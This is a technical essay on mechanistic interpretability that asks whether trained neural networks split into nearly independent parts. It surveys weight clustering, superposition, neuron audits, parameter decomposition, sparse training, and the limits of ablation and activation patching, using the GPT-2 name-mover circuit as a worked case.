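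1. Assuming that a part's function is to prevent whatever goes wrong without it. An engine may sputter when a spark plug is missing, but that doesn't make spark plugs "sputter suppressors". It is the same mistake to assume that a part's function is whatever happens when someone stimulates it.
2. Assuming that each part has one function and each function one part. Biologists knew that haemoglobin carries oxygen, and so were slow to notice that it also helps to transport nitric oxide. They can also overlook parts that contribute to a function but stay constant throughout the experiment.
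3. Ignoring the effects of the experiment itself. Ecologists estimate the size of a population by marking animals and seeing how many they catch again, but the marks may affect the animals' chances of survival.
4. Mistaking a means for an end. Medical textbooks often treat the survival of the individual as the purpose of the body's design, while an evolutionary biologist sees survival as a means of producing fertile offspring.
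5. Starting with the wrong list of functions. Someone who knew about hair-dryers but not about engines might ask how well a car's exhaust pipe dries hair.

Researchers can easily misjudge what a part of a neural network does by looking at what goes wrong when they remove it. If a model starts repeating itself when a researcher ablates an attention head, the head might suppress repetition, but it might equally do something else that the model needs in order to write normally. A harder mistake to notice is assuming that a model divides up its work into the tasks described in psychology textbooks. A researcher who searches a model for the part that performs one of those tasks has already made this assumption.

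Wimsatt recommends moving the boundary of the system under study and checking whether the results change. When researchers simplify, they tend to start with whatever lies outside the boundary and simplify it most, so they underestimate its influence. This advice would be pointless if no system had parts with functions. The fallacies support doubting particular localizations much more strongly than they support giving up on localization.

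### Interpretable parts and uninterpretable wholes

Similar arguments have been common in AI safety. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out that a person can understand how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, yet still not understand what the trained network is doing. A system may therefore not be interpretable even to someone who understands all its lowest-level parts and how they connect.

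Wentworth criticizes the idea of hiring thousands of researchers to interpret one small circuit each. Someone could watch each logic gate in a computer and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but the program could still be malicious. As the number of pieces grows, more of the problem lies in putting them together.

Wentworth's example shows that understanding one set of parts may not be enough to explain a system, but another set might be. Transistors are the wrong parts to study because they work the same way whether the computer is running a spreadsheet or a chess program, so they can't explain the difference. This is a better reply than pointing out that people build enormous systems out of parts they understand, such as operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code. Engineers design those systems with clean interfaces, but nobody designs the internal interfaces of a trained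 network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the mind, and that researchers should study them from the top down. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They reason that if so short a description captured what the model does, the model would not need to be so large, and that a short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

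This is a convincing argument against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph. An explanation of a subsystem attempts much less, since most of the model's weights may have little to do with the behaviour being explained. But the point about rare cases still applies to anyone who wants to rule out a behaviour. Gross and colleagues had to allow for everything their explanation left out, even in a model with one attention head.

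Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record up to May 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These disappointments are stronger evidence against particular methods than against the existence of parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model often behaves much the same after someone removes whole layers, but that may show only that the layers can stand in for each other.

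They recommend representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. Such a pattern is often a direction in the model's activations, and interpretability researchers already count directions as parts. Their comparison with the weather has a similar problem, because meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours, even though they don't track every molecule. This is decomposition without localization, since the boxes don't correspond to separate sub-tasks in producing a storm.

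### Whether the dispute is about the word "part"

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a part. Burnston says critics of mechanism attack atomism, the view that each part has a fixed function that researchers can describe with little reference to the rest of the system. He agrees that complex systems are counterexamples to atomism, but he defends contextualism, which requires only that the parts do different things within a given context and allows their functions to change between contexts.

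In one of Burnston's examples, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a cursor using signals from an electrode in the motor cortex. The same cells were active in both tasks, but the timing of their firing relative to the brain's background rhythm differed. Each timing pattern came back whenever the monkeys repeated that task. Burnston concludes that these cells have two functions, and that researchers can tell which one is in use.

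Silberstein's follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, suggests that such replies leave mechanists with a dilemma. If they require both decomposition and localization, their account is false of many biological systems, but if they drop the requirement, almost any causal explanation counts as mechanistic and the term no longer picks out a distinct kind of explanation. Burnston agrees that mechanists can't give up decomposition, but thinks they can keep it by limiting each decomposition to a context. Each side can also accept that the other's models describe something real. *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (2020) argues that psychological and neural models may depict different causal structures in the same brain.

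A practical problem with Burnston's solution is that a contextualist's list of a part's functions is always open to revision, because the next context may reveal a new one. A researcher who has studied a part in ten contexts may not be able to predict what it will do in the eleventh, or what else will change if an engineer removes it. Burnston's answer is to find out which changes of context matter. For instance, cells in one visual area represent depth whether or not the object is moving, so a researcher can generalize about depth across both conditions. Researchers have to find out how far this works for each part.

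The claim that a system can't be explained part by part can then be restated without the word "part" as the claim that, over some range of conditions, no small set of components predicts or controls the behaviour better than an equally simple description of the whole. Whether this is true may depend on the behaviour and the choice of components, even within the same model. In the network with four connections, knowing any two leaves two of the four answers undecided, so half the connections aren't enough to predict its behaviour. But an engineer can change one answer without affecting the other three by adjusting the weights along the right direction.

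## Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable

How separable a network's parts are is partly an empirical question. Researchers have looked for separable parts among a network's weights, neurons, groups of neurons, and components extracted from the weights. We can judge their results by Simon's criterion that interaction between groups must be small compared with interaction within them. But few of these studies measured interaction directly, and whether a network meets the criterion can depend on the kind of input.

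### Clusters of weights

The simplest measurements look only at the sizes of the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided networks into 12 groups of neurons and scored each division with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total connection weight at each neuron, summed over the group. Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. The n-cut is 0 if no connections cross between groups. It is about 11 if neurons are assigned at random to 12 equal groups, because about eleven-twelfths of each group's weight then leads outside it. One set of networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, close to the random figure.

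Training usually lowered the score, but part of that improvement could be trivial, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones may divide fairly well wherever the large weights happen to be. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six well-known image classifiers, trained by other researchers on the ImageNet collection of photographs, all divided better than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were less consistent. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, every network trained on pictures of clothing divided better than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one in ten did so, and half divided worse than all their copies.

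If a trained network scores as more modular than a shuffled copy of itself, training has arranged the weights, but the links between groups may still be strong. The 2020 paper calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and Simon's criterion depends on the absolute score. The standard graph measure of modularity is also relative. As Lange and colleagues point out, it compares a network with one whose links are random, so a high score doesn't mean the network is modular in the engineer's sense.

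Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing the halves separately and combining the results at the end would help. Networks trained on the sums divided better relative to their shuffled copies but no better in absolute terms, so even a task with two separable parts didn't produce clearly weaker links between groups.

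Larger parts of language models don't divide neatly by task either. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) recorded which modules of three Llama-family models mattered for which sets of questions, and linked the modules to the cognitive skills those questions require. The modules formed communities, each with its own mix of skills, but the skills that grouped together didn't match standard categories such as memory and language. Retraining only the modules associated with a skill had no clear advantage over retraining the same number of random modules, and retraining all the modules worked best. The communities also group modules that matter for the same skills, which is little evidence of how strongly those modules interact.

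### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is a reason to expect neurons to be the wrong units for any such measurement. A network with two neurons can store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose feature 1 sets the two neurons to (1, 0), feature 2 to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 to (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are present, their contributions add. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

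| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the network reads it perfectly. When two are present, each halves the reading of the other, and when all three are present, they cancel out completely. So features 1 and 2 interact only on inputs that contain both, and a researcher who tested only text where they never occur together would find two separate mechanisms. A network can tolerate this interference if most features are rare, because most pairs then seldom occur together.

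Individual neurons are a poor choice of parts here. Setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1 but also lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75, so the neuron seems to contribute to all three. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

Superposition also makes weights misleading. In the example, whatever writes feature 1 connects with strength 1 to whatever reads feature 1, as intended, and with strength −0.5 to whatever reads feature 2. The second connection is unwanted, but it has no effect unless both features are present. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, found that many connections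 between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Those features would appear coupled in a table of connection strengths, even though their interactions on ordinary text would all be zero.

### What neurons with one job show

Researchers now disagree about whether real networks pack unrelated features into their neurons like this. Many had concluded that they do, partly because of examples like a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread their best evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several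 unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were still unexplained. Much of the remaining untidiness seems to come from neurons whose job expanded to neighbouring cases. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditors to ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Cammarata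 calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

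These results make neurons more promising as parts, but they don't measure the coupling between them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that is active only in certain contexts. The vector can have a clear meaning whatever the other neurons do, but how strongly the neuron adds it depends on the output of earlier layers. For example, a neuron that fires only when two earlier neurons both fire may have a clear function, but it makes those two neurons interact as strongly as the inputs of an AND gate.

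The evidence on factual recall suggests that this kind of dependence is common. In their first study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If changing one neuron has little effect but changing many together has a large effect, the neurons interact strongly, even if each one is easy to interpret.

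Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, come closer to measuring how much of a network can be left out. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each token, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Because they removed the weak activations at the same time, the test would have detected weak activations that mattered only in combination, provided they mattered often enough to affect the average loss.

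The neurons that remained could still depend on one another in complicated ways, and there are a lot of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose.

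| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure also made the result look somewhat better than it was, because Tigges and colleagues didn't touch the model's shared expert, which runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share was about 18%.

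The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and these form about 41 billion pairs. Even if a short phrase could describe what each neuron does, a researcher would still need a way to find which pairs interact. The set of neurons also changes from token to token, so most of the network may be necessary even though each token needs only a small share of it.

### Groups of neurons that work together

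A more direct test is to find groups of neurons and check whether each group can work without the others. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then looked for tightly linked communities in the resulting graph, without deciding in advance what the communities should do.

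They then tested the communities on new prompts. To pass on a given prompt, a community had to meet three conditions within some set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers leaves the prediction nearly the same.
- Removing both changes the prediction substantially, which shows that those layers matter for the prompt at all.

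The second and third tests spared a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

One community consists of six neurons, out of 86,016 in six layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", the model gave its preferred next word an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while removing nearly all the others changed it by 0.08.

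Removing both changed it by 0.38. If the two effects simply added, the change would have been 0.50, so the interaction between the community and the other neurons is about −0.12. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one neuron in the community does almost no damage, while removing several can be very disruptive, so nearly all of the 0.42 comes from interaction among the six. On these figures, interaction inside the group is three or four times as strong as interaction with the rest, although the calculation is approximate because it uses averages of absolute changes. This is the pattern Simon described, but the difference is much smaller than in the building with two rooms, where heat passed a hundred times faster inside a room than between rooms.

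Other communities close parentheses, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", copy a filename from earlier in the text, or help with addition and multiplication. At least one community of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, including prompts where the community accounted for only one layer's contribution. The figure fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve. They say the other prompts may involve computations that aren't confined to a few neurons, or the method may have missed some communities.

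The tests also leave in place all the attention heads, and all the MLP neurons in layers outside the chosen set, and the community may depend heavily on both. So the result supports near-decomposability only between a small group and its neighbours in the same layers, and only on perhaps a tenth of ordinary text. The behaviours are mostly simple, such as grammar, formatting and arithmetic.

### Splitting the weights into components

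If neither single neurons nor groups of them are the right parts, researchers can try to extract better ones from the weights. In early 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It writes all of a network's weights W as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

where each component P is a complete set of weights, most of which may be zero. A training procedure adjusts the components so that they add up to the original network, only a few are necessary on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. A component can include fractions of many neurons in several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions. But it was expensive to run and sensitive to its settings, and the researchers hadn't scaled it beyond toy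 networks.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey followed it later that year with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which needs less compute and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. They used it on slightly larger networks. For each input, the method estimates how important each component is. It then shrinks the components by random amounts, allowing unimportant ones to shrink the most, and penalizes any change in the output. This comes much closer to Simon's criterion than clustering weights does. Shrinking several components at once can reveal that each of two components can compensate for the loss of the other, but because the method tries combinations at random, it could miss a rare one that matters.

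A language model provides some evidence too. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD, another parameter decomposition method, found fewer active components in a model's MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the layers implemented more mechanisms than they have neurons, one would expect the opposite. Linsefors thinks models compress features into the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not into MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

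If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's clean neurons are compatible with the interference that Turner and colleagues study. Each neuron could have one function and still pick up traces of signals for other neurons, because they all share one stream. An explanation that cites only a few neurons would have to treat this interference as noise, which is safe only on inputs where the interference stays small.

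### Networks trained to come apart

Developers can train a network to have separable parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary one. One mild method adds a training penalty for being hard to divide. Filan and colleagues did this for a small digit classifier with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it became easier to cluster with little loss of accuracy. But Golechha and colleagues found that weakly connected clusters don't necessarily specialize by task.

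In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss.

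One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks and the other distinguishes single from double. The head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

Sparse models offer better grounds for ignoring the rest of the network than weight clustering does, because a weight of zero removes a direct connection, while a small weight can still determine whether a neuron fires. However, fixing everything else at its average tests this only for prompts from one task. Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser reduces a model's ability, and although larger models offer a better trade-off, Gao and colleagues found it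 hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where a network learns something by letting each training example change only the weights the developer has chosen for it. In one experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into a short code and reconstructed them. Cloud and colleagues sent the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They also used the method on language models, confining a topic to one region during training and then deleting the region to remove what the model had learned about that topic.

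If a model's other abilities survive when a region is deleted, they don't rely much on that region, but the region may still rely on the rest of the model. A part of a language model that stores facts about viruses, for example, presumably needs other parts to process the question. The deletion result is enough for someone who wants to remove those facts, but an explanation of how the model recalls them would have to include what the region receives from the rest of the model.

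Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue for changing the hardware as well. Current chips exchange large amounts of information quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical. They propose machines whose nodes communicate less but can each do more complicated work, so that features interact less across the system. One of their models for this is the generalized additive model, which predicts an outcome with a sum

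y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each input has its own function f, so the inputs don't interact and a researcher can study each function separately. But most real problems involve interactions, and the number of terms needed to represent them soon becomes unmanageable. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and more than a million combinations of two or more.

Seet and colleagues base their case for localized hardware on analogy and a survey of possible hardware, and they expect this hardware to compete with ordinary networks only on smaller datasets. The closest experimental support they cite is brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes connections between neurons. It made networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks. They don't expect companies to sacrifice performance for interpretability alone, so they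 hope that localized hardware will also save enough energy to be worth adopting.

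## Whether experiments on a part show that it does the work

Few trained networks divide into clearly separate parts, so a researcher who explains a behaviour by studying one part usually needs experiments on that part to support the explanation. Craver and colleagues developed their tests with organisms like the roundworm in mind, but we can match those tests fairly naturally to interpretability tools.

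| Test | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | Block the neuron while touching the head | Ablate the part, or patch in its activity from a corrupted prompt |
| Stimulate | Drive the neuron with a current | Steer the model, or restore the part's clean activity in a corrupted run |
| Detect | Record the neuron during a retreat | Record the part's activity, or train a probe on it |
| Match | Use the same kind and range of firing throughout | Keep the part's activity within values that ordinary prompts produce |

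The two sets of methods may also be related through causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of intermediate steps. Activation patching came out of that field, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the philosophers' tests reduce to it.

Interpretability experiments can easily break the matching condition. Setting a part to zero may give it a value it never has on real text, and according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, zero ablation does this by construction. The result may then reflect the unusual value as much as the loss of the part's contribution. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed a head in the last layer of a small model. The score of the correct next token sometimes went up, even though the head's output had been adding to that score. Removing the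 output had shrunk the residual stream, so the model's final rescaling step amplified what was left.

Patching in a value from a related prompt at least gives the part a value that the model itself produced. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to everything outside a circuit. It checks whether the circuit still works for every value that inputs close to a given one could produce in the rest of the network, instead of fixing the rest at zero or at its average.

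Two experiments can also fail to match because they concern different directions. A probe may read a property along one direction while a steering vector lies along another. Detection and stimulation then involve different activities, even if researchers give both directions the same name.

### The circuit that picks the right name

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is a good case for these tests because other researchers have experimented on it often. When a sentence about Mary and John ends "John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the test sentences. The circuit's 26 attention heads reproduce 87% of the average difference between the two scores. They find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

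Some of the heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four others, the S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject), use this information to turn three Name Mover heads' attention away from "John". The Name Movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The Name Movers do well on detection, giving the right name 59% of their attention on average. The more attention they give a name, the more strongly they push the output towards it. Wang and colleagues measured the heads' effect on the answer with path patching, which replaces a head's activity only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activity from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, and let it reach the output without passing through any other attention head. Patching the Name Movers this way greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

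Patching can also show what kind of information a part passes on. The heads that detect the repeated name mostly send the S-Inhibition heads its position in the sentence, not the name itself. Wang and colleagues found that altering only the position signal reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much as patching those heads.

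The explanation also leads to a prediction that anyone can check without looking inside the model. If the model discards whichever name appears twice, it should have trouble when both names do. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted another mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this experiment without knowing about the circuit, and that their account doesn't fully explain what the model does with the longer prompts.

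### Heads that take over

Yet when Wang and colleagues inhibited the Name Movers by knocking out all of them at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these Backup Name Movers. As in the kidney problem, the small effect doesn't show that the Name Movers were idle. Path patching had found a large effect because it kept the other heads from reacting.

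To see why the choice of experiment matters, suppose two components, A and B, are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

| Experiment | A | B | Output of "A or B" | Output of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, knock out A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, knock out B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, knock out both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
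| Corrupted run, restore A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that in interpretability studies, calling a method causal usually means that it tests what would have happened if a component had been different. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, such a test detects no effect from either one, because switching off just one leaves the output unchanged.

But restoring A to the corrupted run brings back the whole behaviour. A is then on and B is off, exactly as they are after knocking out B in the clean run. One experiment shows no effect and the other a full effect only because they start from different states. For an AND gate, knocking out one component has a full effect and restoring one has none. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to classify the connections in a circuit. A connection that shows up only when researchers restore clean activity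 belongs to an OR gate, and one that shows up only when they corrupt it belongs to an AND gate.

The Name Movers look like part of an OR gate. Removing them lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, but when Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored the clean activity of a three-head Name Mover circuit in corrupted runs, about 96% of that preference returned. Because the Name Movers' clean output already contains the answer, this result shows only that these heads deliver the name. Other heads may have worked out which name to deliver.

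The MLP blocks are redundant too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out any one block after the first, the model still did the task well, but when they knocked out all of those blocks together, it couldn't do the task at all.

The comparison with kidneys is imperfect because both kidneys normally work, while the backup heads mostly contribute little when the Name Movers are intact. Before the knockout, four of the eight backups behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues count all eight among the 26 heads in their circuit. Yet a smaller circuit without the backups, and without some heads that make the right answer less likely, was about as faithful as the full one. The backups seem necessary for predicting what happens when the model is damaged, but not for explaining why the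 undamaged model outputs "Mary".

Self-repair, the general name for this compensation, also happens outside specially written sentences. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one layer of attention heads led a later layer to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. They calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5 logits but ablating the head lowers the token's logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

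Many heads in later layers showed this pattern, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Adding back a fixed percentage therefore can't correct an ablation score. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step that also distorts zero ablations, rather than from other heads or neurons reacting.

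### When every patch works and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no other component compensates for the ablated one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this with an idealized model in which the components' contributions are added and the sign of the total determines the answer. Suppose the model has two components. On one prompt, each contributes −½, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". On another, each contributes 1, so the total is 2 and the answer is "yes".

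Patching either component from the "yes" prompt into the "no" prompt gives 1 − ½ = ½, which changes the answer to "yes". Ablating either component on the "no" prompt leaves −½, so the answer is still "no". The two experiments give different results even though the interaction between the components is zero.

Patching and ablation measure different quantities. Patching a component changes the total by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts (here 1½), while ablating it removes its contribution on the current prompt (here −½). Neither value limits how large or small the other can be.

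Khemais found a milder version in a small trained transformer. The network is given a list of keys and values and must look up one of the keys. A marker indicates whether the key appears in plain form or in a code. Copying the output of the first MLP block between prompts with different markers flipped the answer 85% of the time. But ablating the weights that feed the same place still left 57% of answers correct, and far fewer should have been correct if that part were necessary.

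In another of these networks, an ablation can easily suggest the wrong function. When Khemais removed one attention head, the network decoded plain keys as if they were in code on 93% of the test prompts for that error. When he removed the same head together with the MLP block in its layer, the network made the opposite error, reading coded keys as if they were plain on 98% of the corresponding prompts. The first result alone might lead someone to conclude that the head prevents unnecessary decoding, but the second does not support that conclusion.

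### What patching one place at a time can miss

Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output normally equals A's, so b = a. Both start at 0. Under one hypothesis the model's output is b, and under another it is b + 5a(b − a). If an experimenter patches A to 1, B also becomes 1, and the model's output is 1 under both hypotheses. If the experimenter patches B to 1 instead, A stays at 0, and the output is again 1 under both. The extra term is zero unless a is nonzero and b differs from a, which never happens when the experimenter patches only one head. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, the output is 0 under the first hypothesis and −5 under the second.

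Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove how much single patches can miss when the connections between components are idealized. They consider all formulas that combine the components' outputs using terms up to the third degree. If each component depends linearly on earlier ones, single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of this set of formulas for two components, and 71.4% for five. If a normalization step lies between the two components, single patches can miss only terms of the fifth degree or higher, and if a softmax lies between them, no terms can be missed.

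In real models, the main problem is that single patches can give only weak evidence of an interaction. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, and found that no formula up to the third degree was completely undetectable with single patches. However, they could predict from each connection which interaction would be hard to detect. In 171 of the runs, that interaction's mean-square signal was more than ten times as large when they patched both places at once.

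They then ran the missing experiments on the name circuit. Let Y(u, v) be the preference for the right name when an S-Inhibition head's output is u and a Name Mover's output is v, with 0 standing for the normal output of each. The quantity

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero when changing the Name Mover has the same effect whatever the S-Inhibition head is doing. (T is the interaction I(A, B) with its sign reversed, measured while the experimenter prevents B from reacting to A.)

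In a typical run, T was about 2.6% of the Name Mover's usual effect, though the largest value in a run was typically 17%. The values were also small in a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to rounding error.

So a researcher who measures a Name Mover's effect once can reuse that number fairly safely when an S-Inhibition head changes, as long as they hold the Name Mover's own output fixed. That is a big restriction, because the S-Inhibition heads are supposed to work by changing what the Name Movers copy. Kadu and colleagues couldn't have predicted this result from the single patches. A third-degree formula they fitted to that data typically missed T by 7.45 logits, while guessing zero every time would have missed by 0.01.

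### Where an ability is stored and where it is used

A part can be essential while a model runs even if training stored the ability elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in three pairs of Llama models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They gave both models the same prompt and copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the trained model into the base model. For comparison, they also copied activity instead of weights.

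When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, copying activity identified heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons. Copying weights identified mostly neurons in early layers, and the two sets overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of it. Ablating the early neurons also damaged the behaviour, and restoring them brought much of it back.

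Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons create a signal, which the heads then collect and pass on. To check this, they traced which neurons supplied the 20 most important heads in the smallest model. On average, weight patching had also found about half of these neurons. Over all six instructions they studied, the figure was about 35%. This overlap supports their account but leaves much of the heads' input unexplained.

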